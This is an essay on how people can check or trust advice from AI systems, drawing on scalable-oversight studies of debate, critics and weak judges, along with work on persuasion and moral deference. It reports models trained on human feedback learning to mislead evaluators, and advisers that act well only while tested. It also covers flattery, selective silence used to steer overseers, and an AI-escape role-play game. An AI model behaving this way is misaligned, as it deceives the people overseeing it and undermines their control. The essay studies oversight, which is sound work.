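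Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time with no help, 78 per cent with a single AI adviser and 88 per cent after a debate. In earlier research, people who could read the stories answered 89 per cent of such questions correctly. AI judges were right 48, 54 and 76 per cent of the time in the same three conditions. When the researchers made the advisers and debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate after debates but less accurate with a single adviser.

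These are good results, but the judges' only disadvantage was that they hadn't read the story. They could also trust the verified quotations completely, much as a mathematician can trust the kernel that checks a formal proof. A council could use similar software to check that an oracle has quoted a rainfall record correctly, but not to check its prediction of what forty households will think of their new homes in ten years.

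A single adviser was also easy for debate to beat, because it argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed it would score 50 per cent. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser's side was chosen at random. But when the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question themselves, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. So debate may have helped with the stories mainly because the debaters told judges what was in them.

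### Judges who can see the whole problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a later experiment that withheld no information from the judge. A strong AI model proposed solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. In the baseline, the judge heard only the proposer defend its solution. In the debate, a critic also examined the solution and could agree or disagree with it.

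The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score, macro-F1, weights performance on right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Stronger model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
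| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program would fail, and the judge could trace the program on that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the disagreement without checking it. The first pair gained only 7.3 points with simpler instructions, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. One critique was about as useful as a longer exchange, so a council might get most of the benefit of a debate from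 a single good critic, provided it can check the critic's objections.

Checking usually gets harder as the adviser gets stronger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this with Elo ratings in four games between AI models. In one, the overseer had to find a hidden flaw in a program, and in another it judged a debate. The other two were the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify a secret killer, and a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from a company.

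They also considered checking in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so four stages that each work 90 per cent of the time all succeed only 66 per cent of the time. They estimated success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, using the best number of stages. The rates were 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for hidden flaws and 9.4 per cent for the escape game. All four fall as the gap grows.

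Debate's much higher success rate is partly due to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would pick the right side half the time. More encouragingly, more capable judges generally did better, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In the programming game, stronger models won more often because more of their flawed programs passed the required tests. Among the flawed programs that passed, the flaws were no harder to find when a stronger model had written them. Every player in these games was an AI model, so the success rates may not apply to people.

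### When the adviser is usually right

People can also just believe a good adviser instead of checking its answers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without help. This looks like evidence that people can check an AI system by questioning it.

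The improvement has a simpler possible explanation. Suppose a person knows 40 per cent of the answers, and the assistant is right 75 per cent of the time on the rest. If she answers what she knows and copies the assistant otherwise, she will be right 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85 per cent of the time without checking anything. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and concluded that this strategy could explain some of the improvement. On factual questions, people who asked the assistant more than one thing were less likely to answer correctly. As models learn more, fewer people will know things that the models don't, so the advantage of this strategy over copying every answer will shrink.

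Recchia's team then recruited 192 people for an experiment with difficult two-choice questions that a version of GPT-4 got right 75 per cent of the time. They told the participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. Reading them helped when the model was wrong but had no clear benefit overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

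Carro and her colleagues tested whether debate could correct people's mistaken beliefs. Their five experiments, with 507 people in total, covered scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. About half the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. They chose between two more specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

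Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among judges who read a debate, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among those who questioned a single adviser. Debate therefore seems to have moved some judges from wrong answers to right ones. But the percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 judges, in which case the margin of error on the 57.6 per cent would be about 10 points either way. Judges who had read a debate may have been no more accurate than a coin toss, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

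Combining several judges' verdicts by vote raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not help. Judges who were at least 75 per cent confident were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges in the same sample, so a council could reasonably give more weight to confident verdicts. It should be more careful about using a weaker AI model as a judge, because debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but cut that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

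### Learning whom to trust

Companies often train AI models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the judges make mistakes, a model can earn more reward by exploiting those mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models' answers were wrong.

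The researchers also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers to reading questions or for programs that passed every test. These models gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the models' explanations were often unconvincing, so people marked the answers "unsure". A council that compared two advisers by how convincing they sounded could therefore choose the less accurate one.

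The council might hope to learn from experience which adviser to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Each student answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with the adviser. For each student, the adviser was either always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against an answer the student had been unsure of.

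One group of students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and another group did not. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Adviser's record | Students who learned the answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who never saw the right answers trusted an adviser that had always been wrong as much as one that had always been right. When students did see the answers, the bad adviser still persuaded 61 per cent, although about 40 per cent might have changed their minds by chance because they were so unsure to begin with. They noticed the adviser was often wrong but couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or trying to mislead them.

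In a further, harder test with 420 students, the adviser used the last conversation to argue against a correct answer that the student had been about 95 per cent sure of. With feedback, 67 per cent gave up the correct answer if the adviser had been right before, compared with 21 per cent if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all conditions, the adviser persuaded 42 per cent of students by talking to them but only 17 per cent by just stating an answer.

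These results make the shortage of feedback on major decisions more worrying. The students had only four conversations to learn from, so a council with years of experience might do better. But the students who did learn saw the correct answers within minutes, while a council could wait decades to find out whether a decision was right.

### Persuasion and advice on values

For many questions about values, nobody can show the council a correct answer, even decades later. Researchers can still measure how much an adviser changes people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, the persuader argued for a position on British policy.

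The human experts included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a conversation about something else did, and AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the experts. Among people who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In a separate test, an AI model raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

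The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A model limited to human-length messages at human typing speed made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that it had lied or made things up.

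These results suggest that people can't rely on their own sense of being deceived. They don't show whether people ended up with better opinions, because there is no agreed list of correct policies to compare those opinions with. A council could limit the length of an oracle's answers, or let a critic reply to them. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test a critic, and most of the evidence that critics help comes from questions with known answers.

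People also change their moral judgements in response to AI advice. In the 2023 experiment on sacrificing one life to save five, ChatGPT's advice influenced readers even though it supported the sacrifice on some occasions and opposed it on others. The two positions can't both be right, so a reader's agreement couldn't show that the advice was correct.

Another way to test moral advice is to ask people to rate it alongside a human ethicist's. Suppose residents read an oracle's answer and an ethicist's answer on whether the forty households should have to move, and rate the oracle's as wiser and more trustworthy. The ratings show which answer they preferred, but to treat them as evidence that the answer is right, we would also need to know that people rate right answers more highly than wrong ones.

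We can check this only where there is an answer key, and there the link is often weak. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, the students' first conversation was about a question they had felt very sure of. Among students who disagreed with the adviser, 84 per cent changed their minds when the adviser was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. If the adviser is right half the time, a student's change of mind therefore raises the probability that it was right to

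$$\frac{0.84}{0.84 + 0.57} \approx 0.60$$

The students had been unsure of the last question in the first experiment, and for that question the figures were 76 and 82 per cent. The same calculation gives 48 per cent, which could differ from 50 per cent by chance, so their agreement was no evidence that the adviser was right. People are more likely to ask for advice about things they are unsure of. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with the adviser's success.

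If values just are what people would endorse on reflection, a high rating is some evidence of what they value, but first reactions may be a poor guide even to what the same people will think later. When Hackenburg and his co-authors surveyed people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Some people may have reconsidered, and others may just have forgotten the arguments.

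### An experiment with a hidden answer key

People have clearly succeeded at checking an adviser only on questions whose answers the researchers knew, such as what happened in a story or whether a program works. When nobody knows the answer, experiments can measure trust, persuasion and approval, but not whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. A better experiment would include a question about values, with an answer key that the researchers hide from the judges.

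Suppose researchers build a computer model of a town with 20 possible flood measures, each of which the council can accept or reject. There are about a million combinations, few enough for a computer to score them all using a formula that represents the residents' values. The researchers would then know which plan is best and how far every other plan falls short.

A strong AI adviser recommends one plan to each judge. For half the judges, it recommends the best plan. For the others, it picks the plan from the bottom half of the list that is easiest to defend. The judges don't know which kind of adviser they have. They choose between its plan and the council's current plan, which is in the middle of the list, and nobody tells them afterwards whether they chose well. Some judges also hear from a critic.

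The experiment would have three versions. In the first, the judges can see the formula, so to check the plan they mostly have to work out its effects. In the second, they instead read interviews with fictional residents, which the researchers have written to match the formula, and have to work out from these how much the riverside matters compared with money. The third version uses a real town and no formula. A group of residents spends several weeks comparing a short list of plans without hearing from the adviser, and their final ranking serves as the answer key.

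The main result in each version is the difference between how often judges accept good plans and how often they accept bad ones. With about 390 judges in each group, the researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 60 and 50 per cent. They could also use stronger advisers to see how quickly the difference shrinks, or vary the proportion of hostile advisers, as Miller and his co-authors proposed for chess.

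If judges did almost as well in the second version as in the first, the successes with stories and programs would give us more reason to expect that people can check advice about values. If they did much worse, those successes probably depended on a clear definition of the right answer. The third version would test whether the same pattern holds for real people's values, although the residents' final ranking could be mistaken. All three versions would use a fixed list of plans, so they couldn't show how judges would respond to a plan that nobody had thought of.

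## When it is reasonable to act on advice that cannot be checked

Suppose an AI system designs a particle accelerator and justifies the design with a physics argument that nobody can follow. Its users can approve the design and see whether it works, or reject it. If they reject everything they don't understand, they permanently give up many things the system could do for them. Paul Christiano described this choice in October 2018 in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He hoped that debate might offer a way out, but he found it intimidating to imagine someone who knows no calculus judging between two quantum physicists, and he thought people had a poor record of settling arguments across such large gaps in expertise.

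Refusing advice that cannot be checked is risky even for cautious people, because others may accept it. Christiano expected competition to push developers towards the systems that work best, whether or not anyone can be sure they are safe. A laboratory that insists on understanding every design may fall behind one that doesn't.

People who say that nobody can follow an argument often mean that nobody can follow it in time. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque if the person making a decision can't go through its steps soon enough to use them. Schliesser treats this as a trade-off between the benefit of an answer and the effort of inspecting how it was produced (*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, 2026). Physicists have long accepted such trade-offs by using simulations based on huge numbers of random samples, even when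 nobody could follow every step.

### How sure is sure enough?

Let G be how much better off people will be if they follow the advice and it is right, compared with the best they could do without it. Let L be how much worse off they will be if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the advice is right, they should follow it when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

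Jill, the doctor, has to be more than 98.2 per cent sure that drug B is the cure before she gives it to John instead of the safe drug A, because she would gain only 20 points if she is right and lose 1,080 if she is wrong.

It can also be reasonable to follow an oracle that is unlikely to be trustworthy. Miller and colleagues describe a game with a prize behind one of N doors. The player can open only one door, and only the oracle knows where the prize is. If she ignores the oracle, her chance of winning is 1/N. If she obeys it, she wins whenever it is friendly, so she should obey if the chance of that is above 1/N. With 100 doors, she should listen to an oracle that is 98 per cent likely to be hostile. A chess player in a nearly hopeless position faces much the same choice, because she will probably lose anyway.

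Jill would also need less confidence if the pharmacy ran out of drug A and John would die without treatment, because she would then have to choose between B and C, as in a game with two doors.

| Case | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 doors, prize worth 100 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Jill without drug A | 550 | 550 | 50% |
| Jill with drug A | 20 | 1,080 | 98.2% |
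| Jill with drug A, death at −10,000 | 20 | 10,080 | 99.8% |

The oracle could be equally reliable in all four cases. The standard for acting on its advice depends on the size of the possible loss compared with the possible gain, and both depend on what else the person could do.

Jill can also calculate how much a check is worth. Suppose a laboratory test could show for certain which drug is the cure, giving John an outcome worth 100. If she is 99 per cent sure of the oracle, giving drug B without the test has an expected value of 89, so the test is worth 11 points. If she is only 90 per cent sure, she would give drug A without the test, and the test is worth 20 points. If she is 99.9 per cent sure, the test is worth 1.1 points, and she should skip it if the delay would do John more than 1.1 points of harm.

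The formula ignores how mistakes cluster. Imagine a hospital with 1,000 patients like John and an oracle with a 99.5 per cent chance of being right about each one. If its mistakes are scattered, about five patients will die. If there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the oracle is hostile and wrong about everyone, there will probably be no deaths, but there could be a thousand. The expected number is five either way. The hospital could protect most patients from a hostile oracle by treating them one at a time and stopping after the first few deaths.

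### What a good record can show

The obvious way to become 98.2 per cent sure of an adviser is to look at its record. Suppose the oracle has answered 300 questions without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, n correct answers in a row give the same confidence that it is below about 3/n. Jill would need 164 correct answers in a row to be this confident that the error rate is below her limit of 1 in 55. A council that stood to lose a million times as much as it could gain would need about three million.

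It is reasonable to act on an oracle's uncheckable advice only if the oracle was not chosen for a lucky record. Among 1,000 advisers that each make mistakes 1 per cent of the time, about 49 will answer 300 questions perfectly, and a council that hired one of them for its perfect record would be too confident in its advice.

The new question also has to resemble the ones the oracle has already answered correctly. An oracle that has correctly forecast the river's level 300 times has shown that it can forecast river levels. This is some evidence that it could forecast the cost of a wall, but very little evidence that it could judge whether the town should move forty households.

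An even harder problem is that the adviser may behave well only while people are testing it. The liars in *Deception Chess* used this strategy, giving mostly good advice early on. Suppose Jill starts out 57 per cent sure that the oracle is reliable, 40 per cent sure that it is careless and 3 per cent sure that it is hostile but patient. A long perfect record rules out carelessness. That leaves odds of 57 to 3, so the chance that the oracle is hostile rises to 5 per cent. Another million correct answers wouldn't change that chance, but she should still give drug A.

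She needs a different kind of evidence to get further. Christiano suggests using test cases that a system can't distinguish from real ones, so that it can't behave badly only in real cases, and looking inside the system to see how it reaches its answers. Neither method was ready for this job when he spoke, and a hidden test can still miss a system that behaves badly only after a rare signal.

### Should the oracle's answer replace your own?

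Some philosophers, called preemptionists, argue that if an adviser is reliably better than you, its answer should replace your own reasons, because mixing in a worse judgement can only make you less accurate. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) thinks this is especially risky with AI systems, because users may assume that a system with a good record has already considered everything they know. He thinks they should treat its answer as a strong reason and weigh it with their own.

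Jill's case shows why this can matter. Suppose she has a hunch about which drug is the cure, and her hunches are right 70 per cent of the time. The oracle is right 99 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, the oracle is right about 99.6 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the figure is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.3}{0.99 \times 0.3 + 0.01 \times 0.7} \approx 97.7\%$$

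Jill should never follow her hunch over the oracle's advice. But if they disagree, the probability that the oracle is right falls below 98.2 per cent, so she should give drug A. She would have given B if she had ignored her own opinion.

Lange gives four reasons to withhold or reconsider deference. The question may be outside the area where the system has been tested, the system may show bias or recurring errors, an equally reliable adviser may disagree, or the user may know something that the system probably didn't consider. Otherwise, he says, the user should defer. This is sensible advice, but someone who can't check the answers may have trouble noticing bias in them. Lange thinks few current systems easily qualify for this kind of deference, though some that read medical images come close.

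It would also help if an oracle reported its confidence in each answer. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Schliesser quotes, complains that AI systems usually give no good indication of their confidence. Suppose an oracle is right 97 per cent of the time, which is too low for Jill. If it could accurately mark four-fifths of its answers as 99.5 per cent certain and the rest as 87 per cent certain, its average would still be 97 per cent, but Jill could follow the answers in the first group and give drug A to the other patients.

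### When several advisers agree

If one oracle isn't reliable enough, Jill could ask two. Suppose each is right 90 per cent of the time about which drug is the cure. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 81 per cent of the time and both are wrong 1 per cent of the time. So when they agree, they are right 81 times out of 82, or 98.8 per cent of the time, which is enough for Jill.

Two AI systems that learned from the same text are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose 5 per cent of questions lead every system to the same wrong answer, and each system makes independent mistakes on 5 per cent of the rest. Each system is then right about 90 per cent of the time. When two agree, they are right only 94.2 per cent of the time. When ten agree, that falls to 91.9 per cent, because ten systems will often disagree by chance on an ordinary question but will always agree on a misleading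 one.

Jill should ask what could make the advisers all be wrong at once before she counts them. A laboratory test and an AI system are a better pair than two AI systems, even if the test is less accurate. Extra copies of a single model may add almost no further evidence.

### A theorem about accuracy and trust

Could an oracle ever be so reliable that people could simply assume it was right? Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved that such a system would have a blind spot. Their result depends on how they define four terms:

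- An AI system takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains, for example by answering "don't know".
- It is accurate if it makes no false claims, so that for every instance it either answers correctly or abstains. If it uses randomness, any answer that it has a non-zero chance of giving must be correct.
- A set of people trust it if every one of them assumes that it is accurate.
- It is a human-level reasoning system if, for every instance to which a human has a provably correct solution, it can also solve that instance with some non-zero probability.

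The theorem is that if a system is accurate and some set of people trust it, then it is not a human-level reasoning system. The proof adapts arguments by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Suppose the system, A, is asked to decide whether a program stops on every input. We can write a program G whose input is another program, P, and a supposed record of A examining P. G checks whether the record is genuine and ends with A concluding that P always stops. If so, G runs P on the same input and then gives a different output from P's. Otherwise, G stops at once.

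If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P will stop. People who trust A can use this argument to prove that G always stops. But A can never reach that conclusion. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of A's reasoning. G would have to run itself and give a different output from its own, which is impossible.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to planning. For any accurate, trusted system of a certain kind, there is a goal that people can briefly prove no plan can reach, but the system answers "don't know". They also prove a version for systems that always finish and give probabilities accurate to within 25 percentage points. For any such system, some program provably stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but the system always abstains on it.

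None of this is a reason to reject an oracle's answers. An accurate oracle never gives a wrong answer, and the theorem shows only that it must leave unanswered some questions that people could answer. People's proofs of those answers assume that the oracle is accurate, so they fail if it isn't. The unanswered questions in the theorem's proof refer to the oracle itself, and there is no sign that questions about rivers or drugs do. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that such a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems, but suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems might be asked self-referential questions in practice.

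The theorem also doesn't show how people could know that a system was accurate, which is Jill's real difficulty. But it does show that a system can't be accurate if it always gives a definite answer about whether a program stops, so one thing she should look for is whether the system sometimes answers "don't know".

### Taking someone's word on a moral question

Suppose the council's oracle has an excellent record and says that the forty households should have to move. The councillors believe this only because the oracle said it. Many philosophers think there is something wrong with believing it on that basis, even if it is true.

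Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines Google Morals, a phone app that answers moral questions as a map app gives directions. It seems fine to rely on the map app but not on Google Morals. Howell assumes that there are moral truths and that some people know them, so the difference can't come from doubts about either. He also argues that it doesn't come from a fear of lies, because it would still seem odd to adopt an expert's moral belief after reading it directly from a brain scan. A man with amnesia can sensibly trust his past self about his wife's name, but it seems strange for him to conclude that abortion is wrong because he used to think so.

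Howell thinks deference is sometimes right. Children have to defer to become moral agents, and sociopaths often should. When people can't work out the answer for themselves without great sacrifice, it may almost always be better to defer than to risk doing something impermissible. But he thinks a person who has to defer is in a defective state. If someone asks for advice and comes to see the reasons for it, her belief no longer rests on the adviser's word, and the problem disappears.

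Howell also separates kinds of deference that an oracle's users could easily confuse. The council might ask how many cellars will flood, which is a factual question with moral consequences. It might ask which plan best fits values it already holds. Or it might ask how much the wishes of forty households ought to count. Howell sees no problem with deferring on the factual question and is most troubled by deferring on the last. People can also act on advice without believing it, as he might wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view about which looks best.

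The philosopher David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that, all else being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. When a moral expert is more likely to be right than they are, this duty can require them to defer, and doing so can even be admirable. Enoch agrees that deference seems fishy, but he thinks this is part of a wider discomfort with relying on moral evidence that doesn't show why an act is right or wrong. We want people to respond to the reasons an act is wrong, such as the distress of a family that loses its home, and not just to the fact that it is wrong.

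*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation, that deferring on a moral question looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to an equal. If that is right, deferring to an oracle with much better moral judgement would be fine, but people would first have to establish that its judgement was better. They can't score an adviser's past moral answers without already knowing the right ones. Howell replies that someone can test an adviser on the questions she judges well and then trust it on others. That is possible, but it assumes, as with the 300 river forecasts, that the new questions resemble the old ones.

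Enoch's argument seems stronger when the decision is urgent and mainly affects the person making it. A council has to answer to other people. If it tells forty households that they have to move because an oracle said so, it gives them no reasons they can examine or dispute, even if the oracle was right.

### An adviser that uses your own values

People could avoid the most troubling kind of deference to an oracle by supplying the values themselves. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, proposed software that would base its advice on the user's own principles. A person who cares about the environment may not know which bin to put a cup in, and a shopper who cares about animals can't investigate every box of eggs. The adviser would gather the facts and rank the options by how well they fit the user's principles.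 If users couldn't state their principles, it would ask them questions and infer a set of rules from their answers.

The advice always has the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". People can check the principles against what they care about, although they still have to trust the adviser about the facts. This can give the council a question it can answer instead of a moral verdict. Suppose moving the houses would save the town £1 million compared with building the wall, and the only other difference is that forty households want to stay. The oracle can say that the wall is better if letting a household stay is worth more than £25,000, and leave the council to decide whether it is.

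Giubilini and Savulescu expect users to reject some of the adviser's answers. If a user asks how to do the most good, the adviser might tell her to give half her income to charity. She could decide to give a third instead, or conclude that her principle was too demanding. Adjusting principles and judgements until they fit each other leads to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The user might improve her values this way without taking the adviser's word for anything.

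One proposed answer to the worry about bad values is to add fixed limits, such as a ban on advising anyone to kill or steal, which a panel of moral experts could help to choose. But somebody then has to trust the panel. Its proponents also hope that later versions of the adviser might persuade people to adopt more objective moral codes, which brings back the deference that the design was meant to avoid. *AI Moral Enhancement* distinguishes between "exhaustive" systems, whose users improve morally just by doing as the machine says, and "auxiliary" ones, which help users to make their own decisions. An auxiliary adviser could gradually become an exhaustive one, without any change to its software, if its users stopped thinking about its answers.

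### Is this better than my current plan?

People can also ask for less than the best action. If the council asks whether the wall would be better than its current plan, it only has to examine two plans, and it can run both through the same simulated storms to make differences much easier to see. Suppose flood damage over ten years has a standard deviation of £2 million under each plan. After 10,000 simulations of each with separate storms, the estimated difference in average damage has a standard error of about £28,000. If the council uses the same storms for both and the damages have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error falls to about £6,000.

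We also tend to overestimate the winner less when we choose between two plans than when we choose among many. If two equally good plans are scored with normally distributed errors, the better-looking one will look about 0.56 standard deviations too good on average, compared with 4.9 for the winner among a million. But this helps only if the new plan didn't come from a large search for something that would impress the council. If it did, comparing it with just one other plan doesn't remove the overestimate from that search.

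The council gives up any assurance that it will find a much better plan, even if it repeats the question many times. Suppose the current plan scores 50, a wall alone would score 45, new drains alone 48, and both together 70. If the council considers one change at a time, it will reject each of them and stay at 50. It could also accept twenty small improvements that each take five metres of riverside path, and find it has lost a hundred metres. To guard against this, it should regularly compare the latest plan with the one it started from.

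### What have I overlooked?

When people ask an oracle what they have overlooked, they are asking for specific claims that they can check separately. If the oracle says that the new drainage channel would cross a gas main, the council can ring the gas company. It doesn't have to trust the oracle to do this, because a false alarm would only mean an unnecessary phone call.

Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the plan has a serious flaw, and the oracle would find such a flaw 70 per cent of the time. If it reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

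$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8} \approx 7\%$$

This is progress, but 7 per cent may still be far too high for a dam. A hostile oracle could stay silent on purpose, so its silence would not be evidence. It could also steer the council by listing every flaw in the plans it dislikes and none in its favourite. The council can make such steering harder by asking about every serious option and by getting another adviser to look for flaws. Even so, some flaws, like those in the accelerator, may be impossible to explain to the council.

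### Which step can be undone?

Reversible steps reduce L, so people need less confidence to take them. Suppose a new type of flood barrier would be 20 points better than the current plan if the oracle is right and 180 points worse if it is wrong. The council has to be 90 per cent sure the oracle is right to buy it. But if the council can rent the barrier for a year and send it back at a loss of 5 points, and a year is long enough to reveal any failure, it only has to be 20 per cent sure, since 5/(20 + 5) = 0.2.

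The council can check much of this. It can read the cancellation terms, and it can take the barrier down once to make sure it comes down. It can be much less sure that the trial would reveal a failure. If the trial would reveal only 80 per cent of failures, the expected loss from wrong advice rises to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 180 = 40 points, and the council has to be 67 per cent sure the advice is right. If the barrier fails only in a flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, a year's trial will almost certainly reveal nothing, and the required confidence goes back up to 89.9 per cent. The council would learn more by building a short section in a tank and pumping water against it.

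Some steps are also harder to undo than they look. If people build homes behind the barrier during the trial, sending it back will put them in danger. And some of the best actions may be permanent. The town can't restore the neighbourhood once the forty houses are gone, so a council that accepted only reversible advice would never move them. But if the river rose while the houses were still there, the council couldn't undo the damage.
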